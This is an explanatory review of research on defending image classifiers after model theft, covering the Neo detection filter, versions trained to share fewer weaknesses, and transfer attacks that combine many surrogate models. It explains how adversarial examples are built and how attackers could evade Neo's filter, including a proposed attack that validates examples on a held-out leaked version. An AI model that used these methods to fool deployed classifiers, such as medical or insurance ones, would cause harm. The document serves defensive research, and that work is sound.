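A company that keeps its classifier on its own server doesn't give copies to buyers, but an attacker can still collect several versions. If someone breaks in and steals the model, the company has to replace it, and the same thief may return for the replacement. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes Neo, a system for this situation. Each version stays in service until it leaks. After three breaches, the attacker has white-box access to three versions and wants to fool the fourth.

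The attacker usually wants the classifier to output one particular wrong class. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of insurers that use image classifiers to verify diagnoses. A dishonest doctor has reason to fool these classifiers. The insurer can't easily collect new training data, since one standard collection of 10,015 skin-lesion pictures took 20 years to assemble. Neo, the paper's versioning system, therefore trains every version on the same data.

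A company that notices every breach knows exactly which versions the attacker holds, whereas the carmaker in the earlier example doesn't know which of its thousand customers are colluding. The company can therefore run those versions and compare their answers with the new version's. If it misses a breach, it loses this advantage, because the attacker then has the model that is in service.

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how Neo works, has a tenth of the original training data, and gets every leaked version along with its filter. The attacker can send only a limited number of queries to the current version. The company keeps the rest of the training data offline.

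### Irrelevant pictures in the training data

Neo trains each version from scratch on the real pictures plus a set of irrelevant ones. A classifier of animals and vehicles might learn to label stop signs "ship" and yield signs "frog". The next version gets different irrelevant pictures, or the same ones with different labels. No customer will ever submit these pictures, but learning them changes how the network scores inputs that don't look like ordinary photographs, including adversarial examples.

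The training minimises

(loss on real pictures) + λ × (loss on irrelevant pictures)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The irrelevant pictures in the experiments were faces from a generative adversarial network, a program that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. Similar lists give similar faces. For each class, the company picks a random point in the network's 512-dimensional input space and generates faces from its neighbourhood.

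There are far too many possible versions for an attacker to list in advance. The filter still caught over 98% of attacks when the points for two versions were only 0.4 apart, out of a maximum possible distance of 512.

A network might represent the faces and the real pictures separately, and an attacker could then work only with the part that handles real pictures. To prevent this, Shan and colleagues add a training term that pulls the internal representations of the two kinds of picture together. The versions lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 91.4%, compared with 92.1% for a standard model, and the drop was smaller on the other three tasks.

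### Comparing losses

The filter relies on overfitting. An example tuned to a leaked version may also fool the new one, but probably less convincingly.

Neo measures this with the loss. If a version gives class y a probability of p, its loss for that class is −ln p, so a probability near 1 gives a loss near 0. For each incoming picture x, the filter takes the class y that the new version outputs and calculates

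Δ(x) = max over j of [ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(F_j(x), y)]

where ℓ is the loss, F_new is the new version and F_j is the j-th leaked one. The filter flags the picture if Δ(x) reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the company calculates Δ for a collection of ordinary pictures and chooses the value that only 5% of them exceed, or some other share of false alarms that it can live with. It repeats this after every breach.

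The table gives example results for three pictures, for a company with two leaked versions of its model. The probabilities and the threshold of 0.5 are invented.

| Picture | Class the new version outputs | Probability: new, leaked 1, leaked 2 | Loss: new, leaked 1, leaked 2 | Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | harmless mole | 0.95, 0.97, 0.93 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.07 | 0.02 | accepted |
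| Adversarial, made on leaked version 1 | melanoma | 0.40, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.92, 0.01, 0.51 | 0.91 | flagged |
| Adversarial, made on both | melanoma | 0.70, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.36, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.35 | accepted |

An adversarial example that fails to fool the new version also gets past the filter, but it does no harm. The new version gives the correct class a high probability and the leaked version gives it a low one, so the difference is negative.

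The third row shows a limit of the method. A leaked version's loss can't be below zero, so Δ can never exceed the new version's loss. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter therefore accepts every picture that the new version classifies with a probability above e^(−0.5), or 61%, regardless of the leaked versions' losses. This means it catches only errors that the new version makes with lower confidence. The new version may well be more confident than that on an example from an adversarial region that all versions inherit from the shared training data.

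### What the theorem assumes

Shan and colleagues use a much simpler model of a classifier to prove a lower bound on the difference in loss between the leaked and new versions. In this model, each version's output near the adversarial example is a straight line, and the loss is the squared distance between the output and the target. The two lines have the same slope, but one is higher by an amount D because the versions have different irrelevant pictures. On ordinary inputs, their losses are nearly equal.

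Let u be the gap between the target and the leaked version's output for the adversarial example. The attacker has pushed the loss there below some small value γ, so u lies between −√γ and √γ. On the new version the gap is u − D, and the difference in loss is

(u − D)² − u² = D(D − 2u)

This is smallest when u = √γ, which gives a guaranteed difference of D(D − 2√γ). Theorem 6.1 also gives a higher bound that holds with probability p, if u is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range:

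T = D(D + 2√γ − 4p√γ)

If D is 0.4 and γ is 0.01, the difference is always at least 0.08, and with 95% probability it exceeds 0.088. The company can then separate attacks from ordinary pictures if the losses on ordinary pictures differ by less than this. But if the attacker stops searching at a loss of 0.04, √γ is 0.2 and the guaranteed difference is zero. An attacker may therefore be able to evade the filter by optimising less thoroughly.

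According to another part of the theorem, the attack fails on the new version if D is greater than √γ′ − √γ, where γ′ is the largest loss at which that version still outputs the target class. The proof shows only that some examples in the attacker's range then fail. With γ′ at 0.25, γ at 0.04 and D at 0.4, the condition holds because 0.4 is greater than 0.5 − 0.2, but an example with u = 0.2 still has a loss of 0.04 on the new version, so it transfers.

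Real networks are not straight lines with equal slopes, so the theorem is best read as an explanation of the filter, not a guarantee. It also covers only one leaked version, and the evidence on attackers who optimise jointly against several is experimental.

### Seven to ten breaches

The experiments covered four image tasks and three attacks, each meant to make the model choose a particular wrong class. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the fast gradient sign step many times while keeping the total change within a limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack, or CW, searches for the smallest change that achieves a low loss. EAD is a variant of CW that measures the size of the change differently. Shan and colleagues trained 100 versions of the model for each task and picked the leaked versions and the new version at random.

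On average, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked versions and 86.6% of the time on the next version when the filter was off. So the irrelevant pictures alone do very little to stop transfer, and nearly all the protection comes from the filter. After one breach, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial examples in every combination of task and attack with 5% false alarms, and at least 98.9% with 1% false alarms.

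Shan and colleagues introduced a measure for repeated breaches, the number of breaches recoverable, which is how many versions can leak before attacks on the next one succeed more than 20% of the time. The attacker optimises each example against all the leaked versions at once. The table gives the averages at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Task | PGD | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
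| Skin cancer, seven types | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes of objects | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

These numbers depend on what counts as recovery. Shan and colleagues defend the limit of 20% partly by saying that classifiers for tasks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet misclassify close to 20% of ordinary pictures, but their own CIFAR-10 versions misclassify fewer than 9%. Their other reason is that the attacker needs five attempts on average. That offers some protection if a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. If failures have no consequences and the attempts are independent, five attempts at 20% each have a 67% chance of at least one success.

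The filter would also flag about 50 ordinary scans a day at a hospital that checks 1,000, and if only one scan in a thousand is an attack, nearly every alarm is false. These false alarms are a much bigger burden on the hospital than the accuracy it loses through retraining. Against PGD, a company that tolerates no false alarms can still recover from about four breaches, and one that accepts a 4% false alarm rate can recover from about seven.

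Shan and colleagues compared Neo with joint training methods, using each model as one version and releasing the models in turn. They write in the introduction that such methods recover from less than one breach. Their results support this for TRS, which makes the models' gradients dissimilar and scored between 0.1 and 0.9. But the joint training method of Abdelnabi and Fritz scored between 0.2 and 1.8, including a variant in which every version also had its own architecture. Neo scored far higher than both methods, though the comparison is mostly between having a filter and not having one. Without its filter, Neo would score 0, since 86.6% is well above the limit.

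One rival method did include detection. It plants a different "trapdoor" in each version, an artificial weakness much like an attractor, that leaves a recognisable trace in the result of an attack. The method recovered from between 0.9 and 1.6 breaches. An attack on several versions at once tends to miss the trapdoors, just as averaging weakens fixed attractors.

### Why the filter weakens

On CIFAR-10, the difference in loss for PGD examples fell from 1.62 with one leaked version to 0.60 with seven. Because the loss is a logarithm, a difference of 1.62 means that the leaked version gives the wrong class about five times the probability that the new version does. At 0.60, the ratio is only 1.8. In the single-breach test, the difference reached up to 0.5 for ordinary pictures, which leaves little room for a threshold that separates them from attacks. The share of attacks that the filter caught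 fell to 81%.

The arithmetic is the same as for averaged watermarks, where a mixture of many marks is nearly as far from each colluder's mark as from an innocent buyer's. Suppose each version has an ideal adversarial example, and its loss for any other example is the squared distance from that ideal. If the ideals lie at an average squared distance of s² from a common centre, an attack on n versions together settles at their mean. There the loss on a new version exceeds the average loss on the leaked ones by

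2s²/n

Extra leaked versions help the attacker because the example then fits each of them less closely, which makes it less suspicious, and fits the new version better. In this calculation, seven versions would make the difference seven times smaller. The measured difference fell by a factor of only 2.7, perhaps partly because Neo uses the largest difference among the leaked versions rather than the average.

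The same reasoning explains why Neo does better against stronger attacks. CW and EAD optimise more thoroughly than PGD, so their examples fit the leaked versions more closely and the filter catches them for longer. Neo also withstood more breaches when PGD was allowed a larger change. Most defences get worse as the attack gets stronger, so an attacker used to them might well choose the wrong method here.

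Each breach also makes the system slower and the next theft more valuable. The server has to run every leaked version on every picture, which takes 35 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 after seven breaches, compared with 5 for a single model. Since the filter contains all the earlier versions, a thief who first breaks in after seven breaches gets them all at once. A carmaker could hardly put the filter in its cars either, because the filter would have to include the other customers' copies, and a single buyer would then hold all of them.

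### Attacks designed for Neo

Shan and colleagues tested seven adaptive attacks of two kinds. The first kind tries to fit the leaked versions less closely. For instance, the attacker alters the picture at random during the search, uses a weaker method such as DeepFool, or stops the search at a lower probability. These attacks reduced the number of recoverable breaches by at most about one, because a less thorough search also produces examples that transfer less often.

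One of these attacks uses queries to find the filter's threshold, then moves the example just far enough from its best position to stay below the threshold. Fewer than 36% of the examples fooled the new version, and 37% of those evaded the filter, so the overall success rate was at most 13%. The evasion rate was still much better than ordinary PGD's.

In the second kind, the attacker turns the leaked versions into new ones and attacks those. The attacker can delete some of a version's connections and retrain it, train an imitation on its answers, or try to make it unlearn the generated faces and then teach it others. The unlearning attack was the most effective, reducing the number of recoverable breaches against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. On the skin-cancer task it backfired, because unlearning changed the model so much that the adversarial examples no longer transferred.

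None of the seven attacks tests its results on a held-out leaked version, as colluders could do against adaptive attractors. An attacker with seven versions could search on six of them, run Neo's filter on each example with the seventh as the new version, and keep only those that fool the seventh with a high probability and raise no alarm. These examples would have a fair chance of getting past the next version and its filter too. Shan and colleagues themselves think someone could probably design stronger adaptive attacks.

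### Later tests

Ding and colleagues tested Neo again two years later. Three of the four had worked on Neo, so the test was not independent. They report that as more versions leak, transfer to the next one stays around 90%, while the filter becomes less effective. This fits the earlier numbers. If 90% of examples transfer and the filter misses 19% of them, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time after seven breaches, just under the 20% limit.

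The later paper is less favourable to Neo. Ding and colleagues chose their own versions to reduce transfer, but on CIFAR-10 attacks still succeeded 75.2% of the time against the eighth version. Adding Neo's filter reduced this to 22.5%, and the combination did considerably better than Neo with its own versions. If that was also true at the eighth version, attacks on Neo succeeded more than 22.5% of the time there, and Neo no longer met the standard for recovery after seven breaches. The original paper reports recovery from an average of 7.1 breaches for the same task and attack. Differences in setup may explain some of the discrepancy, because the later paper's attacker submitted only examples that had already fooled at least one leaked version.

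*Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure* (Shin, Yun and Bae, 2026) describes a more recent approach to repeated leaks that doesn't use a filter. It freezes the original network and inserts a small module near the input, trained on adversarial examples made on the leaked model. With one CIFAR-10 network, the repaired model correctly classified 84.8% of adversarial pictures and 90.4% of ordinary ones. The module can recover much of the lost accuracy after training on only 5% of the data, so the company can reset and retrain it quickly after each leak. The company also doesn't have to run old versions on every picture. In the repeated-leak test, however, the adversarial examples came only from the latest leaked model. Optimising against all the leaked models together, the attack that gradually weakens Neo, is harder to defend against.

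## Leaked versions trained to share fewer weaknesses

Neo relies almost entirely on its filter to stop attacks, because most attacks made on the leaked versions also fool the next version. Ding and colleagues try to reduce this transfer. Like Neo, they add irrelevant pictures to the training data, but they choose the pictures deliberately and test each candidate version against the leaked ones before deploying it.

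### Attackable regions

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to output a particular class, such as "harmless mole". The attackable region (AR) of a version contains every input from another class that the version misclassifies as the attacker's chosen class. This definition doesn't limit how much the attacker may change a picture, so the region includes attacks that no real search would find.

If version 1 has leaked and version 2 replaces it, Ding and colleagues define the transfer from one to the other as

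AT(1 → 2) = area(AR₁ ∩ AR₂) / area(AR₁)

where ∩ stands for the overlap of two regions. This is the chance that an input picked at random from version 1's attackable region also fools version 2.

After several leaks, the attacker can choose from all the leaked versions' regions. Let U be their union, the set of inputs that fool at least one leaked version. The compound transferability is the share of U that also lies in the new version's attackable region:

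AT = area(AR_new ∩ U) / area(U)

### How one hidden point tilts the boundary

The theory covers a very simple classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of points in a plane with a straight line. In the paper's numerical example, heights run from −30 to 30. The training points fill two circles of radius 1, one around (100, 0) for the + class and one around (−100, 0) for the − class. The attacker wants the classifier to output +.

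Points to the right of the vertical axis are + and points to the left are −, except within 0.1 of the axis, where the classes are swapped. Because of this swap, no straight line can classify every point correctly.

An SVM chooses the line with the widest margin. If a rubber band were stretched around each class's training points, this line would cut the shortest segment between the two bands in half at a right angle. Here, it is the vertical axis.

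Adding one hidden + point at (95, −28), well below the + circle, stretches the + rubber band down to it and tilts the boundary to roughly y = 7x, with the + side on the right. At the bottom of the plane, the line is now more than four units left of the vertical axis, so this version labels a long thin triangle of − points as +. That triangle is most of its attackable region. A second version, with its hidden point at (95, 28) instead, has a line that tilts the other way and a triangle at the top. Nearly all attacks on the first version are at the bottom and nearly all attacks on the second are at the top, so hardly any input fools both.

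Theorem V.4 gives a condition under which none does. Two versions share no attackable region if their boundaries slope in opposite directions and cross to the right of the swapped band. Every − point is to the left of such a crossing. There the rising line runs below the falling one, the first version answers + only below the rising line, and the second answers + only above the falling line. The proof also allows the lines to cross exactly at the band's edge, as they do in the paper's example:

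y = 7(x − 0.1) and y = −7(x − 0.1)

Each of these versions has an attackable region with an area of 61.4, and the two regions don't overlap.

A hidden + point can't produce these exact lines, however. It can only stretch the + rubber band towards the − class, so the boundary always meets the horizontal axis at 0 or further left. The owner would need hidden − points near (−94.8, 27.8) and (−94.8, −27.8). The difference is negligible for two versions, since the + points above leave an overlap of only 0.07 between regions of about 64 each. It matters more for later versions, whose boundaries have to move further right.

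Ding and colleagues conclude from the linear case that random hidden points are a poor choice, because half the time two of them fall on the same side of the horizontal axis and tilt the boundary the same way. They also conclude that retraining with a new random seed is useless, since an SVM has only one solution for a given set of training points.

The second lesson applies less readily to neural networks, which can reach many different solutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests this with attacks that change 10 bytes of a malicious file. They succeeded 90% of the time on the model the attacker had, but only 35% of the time on one trained with a different seed. When the attacker trained more models and attacked them together, the success rate on that second model rose toward that of a direct attack. Retraining with a new seed can therefore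 help after one leak, but it helps less as the attacker gains more models.

### A bound that rises with the number of versions

For the third version, the owner can use the first version's slope but lower the line by 12:

y = 7(x − 0.1) − 12

The new attackable region is a smaller triangle inside the first, with an area of 21.4. The fourth version is the mirror image of the third, and later versions keep alternating between the two slopes. Each new region lies inside one of the first two, so the area of the union of the leaked regions stays at 122.8 however many more versions leak. The third version's compound transferability is 21.4/122.8, or 0.17.

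According to Theorem V.6, a greedy search, which chooses one version at a time, can build a sequence of N versions whose compound transferability never exceeds a bound α_N. The bound rises with N because the line can drop by only about 12 in total, and the proof spaces the versions evenly within that range. A longer sequence therefore has smaller steps, so the third version is closer to the first and has a larger attackable region, which sets the bound.

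| Versions in the sequence | Step between parallel lines | Area of version 3's region | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 12 | 21.4 | 0.17 |
| 5 or 6 | 6 | 38.8 | 0.32 |
| 7 or 8 | 4 | 45.8 | 0.37 |
| 9 or 10 | 3 | 49.5 | 0.40 |

The paper's main text gives 0.37 for six versions and 0.4 for eight, but its appendix gives the values above, and calculating the areas confirms the appendix's values. As the steps get smaller, the bound approaches 0.5 because the third version's region comes to fill nearly half of the union.

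Ding and colleagues say that the search can be run without knowing N in advance. But the construction in the proof requires N to set the step size, and a company can't know how many times it will be breached.

### What the ratio leaves out

These bounds are less reassuring than they look, because compound transferability is the success rate of an attacker who picks at random from all the attacks that fool any leaked version. Suppose only version 1 has leaked and version 3 is in service. The ratio is 21.4/61.4, or 0.35. If version 2 leaks as well, the ratio drops to 0.17, even though every attack that worked before still works. It drops because the second leak adds another 61.4 units of attacks that fail, and these count in the denominator.

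Even a leaked version put back into service would satisfy the definition. If versions 1 to 4 have leaked and the company reuses version 3, the overlap is still 21.4 and the union still 122.8, so the compound transferability is 0.17. Yet an attacker who tried an example made on version 3 would succeed every time.

In the linear example, the attacker needs only two points to fool every version. The point (−0.5, −29) belongs to the − class but fools every odd-numbered version, and (−0.5, 29) does the same for every even-numbered one. An attacker who has stolen the first two versions can find both points and fool any later version by trying one and then the other. The bound doesn't reflect this because it gives these two points no more weight than the rest of the union.

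Ding and colleagues also consider a cautious attacker, who uses only examples that fool every leaked version. This is the all-copies filter applied to leaked versions. The cautious attacker works in the intersection of the leaked regions, here called I, and the corresponding ratio is

area(AR_new ∩ I) / area(I)

In the linear sequence, I is empty once the first two versions have leaked, because their regions don't overlap. A cautious attacker would then have nothing to submit. If networks behaved this way, colluders would gain nothing from the all-copies filter.

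### From hidden points to hidden pictures

A deep network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and its last step computes the class scores from them. The linear theory applies most directly to this last step, with points in the feature space replacing points in the plane. The owner therefore needs pictures whose features lie at a chosen point. Ding and colleagues describe a way to obtain them.

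1. They train an original model on the real training data alone and use it to calculate features.
2. For the class they want to protect, they look for pictures whose features are far from the class average. They multiply these features by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5, which moves them further out, and keep the results as candidate hidden points.
3. For each hidden point, they take 2,000 artificial images from a generative adversarial network and alter each one, in up to 100 steps, until its features nearly match the point. All these images get the label of the protected class.
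4. They train a new version from scratch on the real data and some of the hidden images, in a number equal to 20% of the protected class's training pictures.
5. They repeat this to build a pool of 50 versions. After each breach, they attack all the leaked versions together with PGD, try the resulting examples on every unused version in the pool, and deploy the one that the fewest examples fool.

Each version has a single hidden point per protected class because several points might pull the boundary in different directions and cancel out.

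Ding and colleagues expected attacks to transfer less between versions produced from hidden points that were far apart, but they found no meaningful correlation under any of three measures of distance. They therefore train and test 50 candidates instead of calculating the best point. They select among these using PGD attacks on test pictures, and the main results also come from PGD, so those results probably overstate the chosen sequence's performance a little.

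Selection explains only part of the improvement. In one test on CIFAR-10, the researchers chose a breached version with low average transfer to the other 49. Transfer was below 20% for 25 of them and below 40% for all 49. This breached version was a favourable choice, but with Neo's randomly chosen pictures, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against every version after the second.

### Success after one to seven leaks

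The experiments covered CIFAR-10, skin cancer and faces, three of Neo's four tasks. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and faces, but rose from 88.7% to 90.5% on skin cancer. The team suggests the hidden pictures help there because the real data are scarce.

For each task, the team selected a sequence of eight versions. When the attacker used only one leaked version to attack another version, the transfer rate averaged 19% on CIFAR-10, 13% on skin cancer and 2% on faces. Success was much higher when the attacker combined several leaked versions.

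The next table gives the combined attack's success rate on CIFAR-10. The filter is Neo's. The ordinary attacker optimises each example against all the leaked versions together and submits the ones that fool at least one version. The cautious attacker submits only the ones that fool all of them.

| Leaked versions | Ordinary attacker | Cautious attacker | Ordinary, with filter | Cautious, with filter |
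|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 35% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 61% | 66% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 77% | 25% | 27% |
| 7 | 75% | 84% | 22% | 28% |

The two attackers follow the same rule when they have one leaked version, but their filtered results still differ by a percentage point, so differences of that size mean little.

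Without the filter, a single leaked version barely helps the attacker, but seven let three quarters of the ordinary attacker's examples through. If the attacker instead made seven separate attempts, one on each leaked version, and each had an independent 19% chance of success, at least one would succeed 77% of the time. Searching on all seven versions together gives the attacker about the same chance with a single picture.

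The cautious attacker does only slightly better because more than 90% of the ordinary attacker's examples already fool every leaked version. If that share also holds after seven leaks, nearly all successes against the new version come from these examples, and the few that fail on at least one leaked version almost never fool it.

So both attackers work mostly in the intersection, and neither experiment measures compound transferability as the theory defines it. Ding and colleagues say that the rising success rates agree with their analysis, but they agree only in direction. The linear theory's bound of 0.37 for eight versions assumes an attacker who picks at random from the union, while the measured 75% comes from one who searches for examples that fool every leaked version at once. A more basic difference is that no input in the plane fools both of the first two linear versions, whereas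 the attack on networks regularly finds pictures that fool all the leaked ones.

### With and without Neo's filter

Without the filter, the new versions meet Neo's 20% standard for recovery after only one leak. With the filter, after four leaks, they barely meet it against the ordinary attacker and narrowly miss it against the cautious one.

Neo does much worse in the same tests. After seven leaks, the ordinary attacker succeeded 99.9% of the time against randomly chosen versions without the filter and 56.1% with it. For optimised versions, the figures were 75.2% and 22.5%. Optimising the versions therefore also makes the filter more effective. The filter's threshold may explain part of the gap between the 56.1% and Neo's original results, but Ding's paper gives no false alarm rate.

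The team also compared the optimised versions with models trained from different random starting weights, models trained on the data in a different order, and models trained jointly with TRS. The optimised versions resisted the combined attack best. The ranking was the same for the CW and EAD attacks and when VGG-16 replaced ResNet-18.

TRS was compared only on CIFAR-10, because on the other tasks it had trouble converging and one pass through the training data took more than 16 hours. On CIFAR-10, one pass with TRS took over 100 minutes for eight models, compared with 29 minutes for the whole pool of 50 optimised versions. A company using TRS also has to decide how many versions it wants before training begins, whereas it can add to the pool of optimised versions at any time.

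### Protecting more than one class

The main experiments protect only the class the attacker wants. This suits an insurer that worries mainly about one false diagnosis, but a carmaker has to worry about every possible misreading of a stop sign. When Ding and colleagues protected three classes instead of one, the attack's success rate after seven leaks rose from 75.2% to 85.8% without the filter and from 22.5% to 27.0% with it. They did not test ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because training the pool of versions would have taken too many resources. They describe the resources needed to protect many classes at once as an unsolved problem.

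The selection step also requires the owner to know which versions have leaked, so it doesn't suit the carmaker, which has to hand out all its copies before any attack begins. The carmaker could still choose copies with low transfer between each pair, but that guarantees little protection against an attacker who combines several. In one CIFAR-10 sequence, transfer between two versions averaged only 19%, but an attacker with seven versions succeeded 75% of the time.

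## Attacks that combine separately trained models

An attacker who can't get a copy of the victim's classifier can still train or download other classifiers for the same task, known as surrogates. The attacker searches for an input that fools several surrogates at once, then presents it to the victim's model, which the attacker has never probed. Trained image classifiers are easy to find online, so researchers have tried this attack with up to 64 models.

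### Four networks against a fifth

The method goes back to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* by Yanpei Liu, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2016). They used five networks trained on ImageNet, three of them ResNets, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Each network served once as the victim, with the other four as surrogates. The table compares attacks that used all four surrogates with attacks that used only one.

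| Victim | Any wrong class, one surrogate | Any wrong class, four surrogates | Chosen class, one surrogate | Chosen class, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Attacks built on one surrogate usually caused some error but almost never produced the class the attacker wanted. With four surrogates, the attack on a ResNet produced that class about 40% of the time. It did much worse on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no similar architecture among the surrogates.

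The changes were large: when the attack aimed for a chosen class, the typical pixel moved by about 30 on a scale of 0 to 255 with four surrogates, and by about 23 with one. This difference could explain part of the improvement, although larger changes did not help single-surrogate attacks. When the aim was any wrong class, the four-surrogate attack did better with a smaller change, of about 17.

Combining the five networks helped even though their gradients were almost at right angles to one another. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a picture, but this search took 100 steps. When Yanpei Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries on a plane through one test picture, the boundaries of all five networks lay close together. The region where VGG-16 was correct also contained a small hole where it was wrong. An adversarial example from that hole would fool only VGG-16,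 much as an attractor produces errors that only one copy makes.

A second plot showed where each network predicted the attacker's chosen class. The four surrogates' regions nearly coincided, and the victim's region was much smaller but had almost the same centre. An attacker would therefore miss the victim's region by stopping at the edge of the surrogates' regions, but would probably reach it by continuing towards the centre.

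### Averaging predictions, scores or losses

There are several ways to combine surrogates. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

where z_j is the logit for class j. The loss is −ln p, as before. With K surrogates that give the attacker's chosen class probabilities of p₁ to p_K, the attacker can minimise

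- the loss of the average prediction, −ln((p₁ + … + p_K)/K);
- the loss after averaging the logits and converting the result into probabilities;
- the average loss, −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)/K.

An attack can average the surrogates' losses, predictions or logits, and this choice determines how much weight each surrogate has in the next step of the search. The weight is the size of the average's derivative with respect to that surrogate's logit for the target class. Suppose the target is "yield", and three surrogates currently give it probabilities p of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.90. Averaging the losses gives weights proportional to 1 − p, which are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.10. Averaging the predictions gives weights proportional to p(1 − p), which are about 0.01, 0.25 and 0.09. Averaging the logits gives every surrogate the same weight.

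| What the attacker averages | Surrogate at 0.01 | Surrogate at 0.50 | Surrogate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 3% | 71% | 26% |
| Logits | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Losses | 62% | 31% | 6% |

When an attack averages the surrogates' predictions, the surrogate that is hardest to fool has almost no influence on the search, which can finish while that surrogate still gives the right answer. Averaging the losses instead gives that surrogate most of the weight, perhaps at the expense of the others. Zhang and colleagues averaged the final outputs of classifier copies, which corresponds to the first row.

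The formula in the 2016 paper also averages predictions, but the team actually calculated a separate update for each surrogate and added the updates together. For any given surrogate, between 1% and 37% of the targeted examples it had helped to produce failed against it. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced averaging logits, and *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020) reports that logits did better than the alternatives in the 2017 paper's experiments.

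*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) ranks attacking the surrogates one after another first, followed by combining their logits, their predictions and their losses, in that order. It favors logits over predictions partly on the grounds that logits give a stronger gradient. Many attacks use only the gradient's sign at each pixel, so its overall strength matters little for them, and the relative weights in the table matter more.

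### Shared vulnerability and diversity

Wei Yao and colleagues analyse combined attacks mathematically in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They imagine a large population of models that training could produce, with the surrogates and the victim both drawn from it. Let L(x) be the average loss of the whole population on an altered picture x. Of all the pictures within the allowed change, one, x*, has the highest average loss. The transferability error of the attacker's picture is how far it falls short:

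TE = L(x*) − L(x)

An attacker with a few surrogates can't calculate L, so they maximise the average loss of the surrogates instead.

For two classes labelled +1 and −1 and the squared loss (f − y)², where f is a model's output and y the correct label, the average loss splits into two parts:

L(x) = (f̄ − y)² + Var(f)

Here f̄ is the mean of the population's outputs and Var(f) is their variance. The decomposition holds because a mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Since L(x*) is fixed, the transferability error falls when either part rises, and they conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

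The split doesn't establish that advice, because both parts describe the whole population, not the attacker's selection. A higher average loss also doesn't always mean that more models are fooled. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a negative output means the model is wrong. If every model outputs −0.5, the average loss is 2.25, all of it vulnerability, and every model is fooled. If half the models output −1 and the other half 0.2, vulnerability is 1.96 and diversity is 0.36. The average loss rises to 2.32, but only half the models are fooled.

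The team also proves an upper limit on the error for N surrogates:

TE ≤ 4R_N + √((18γβ²/N) × ln(2^(2+1/γ) H^(1/α)/δ))

R_N measures how closely the surrogates' losses on some input can match a random pattern of pluses and minuses, which is easier with more complex models. β is the largest possible loss, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. H measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent. α can be any number above 1, and γ is α/(α − 1).

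Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, at least for simple networks whose weights stay within fixed bounds, so using four times as many surrogates halves the limit. Making the surrogates less dependent on each other also lowers the limit, which is a better argument for diversity than the split is.

The limit is more informative about this trend than about any attack that someone could run. With independent surrogates, a δ of 5% and the most favourable γ, the second term alone is about 9.6β/√N. The error can never exceed β, so the limit adds no information until the attacker has at least 92 surrogates. Even with an error of zero, the attacker has only found the best picture available, which may still fail on most models if few errors are common to the whole population.

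The experiments used small networks as surrogates to attack a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded more often as the team added surrogates, up to 18. Vulnerability accounted for nearly all of the loss, and diversity was about a hundred times smaller on CIFAR-10. But the team added simple fully connected networks first and convolutional ones afterwards. Because the victim is convolutional, the later surrogates were more like it, and the test doesn't separate the effect of this similarity from the effect of having more surrogates.

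### From one surrogate to 64

Earlier experiments had tested a limited range of surrogate numbers. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compared 4, 10 and 20 surrogates in an attack that also queries the victim, and found that success rose with the number. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Chuan Liu, Huanran Chen and colleagues went from 1 to 64 surrogates, doubling the number each time. They drew the surrogates at random from 64 public classifiers, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to recent transformers. The victims were seven other classifiers from three families. The attacker had 100 pictures, could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tried to make the victims assign each picture to one of five chosen classes, such as "cat" or "ship".

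The success rate followed

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates. C depends on the victim, the chosen class and the settings of the attack. The slope α was the same for victims of one architecture family when the chosen class was the same. The typical distance between the measurements and the fitted lines was 5 to 6 percentage points, and the results varied a lot when T was small, because the choice of surrogates then mattered more.

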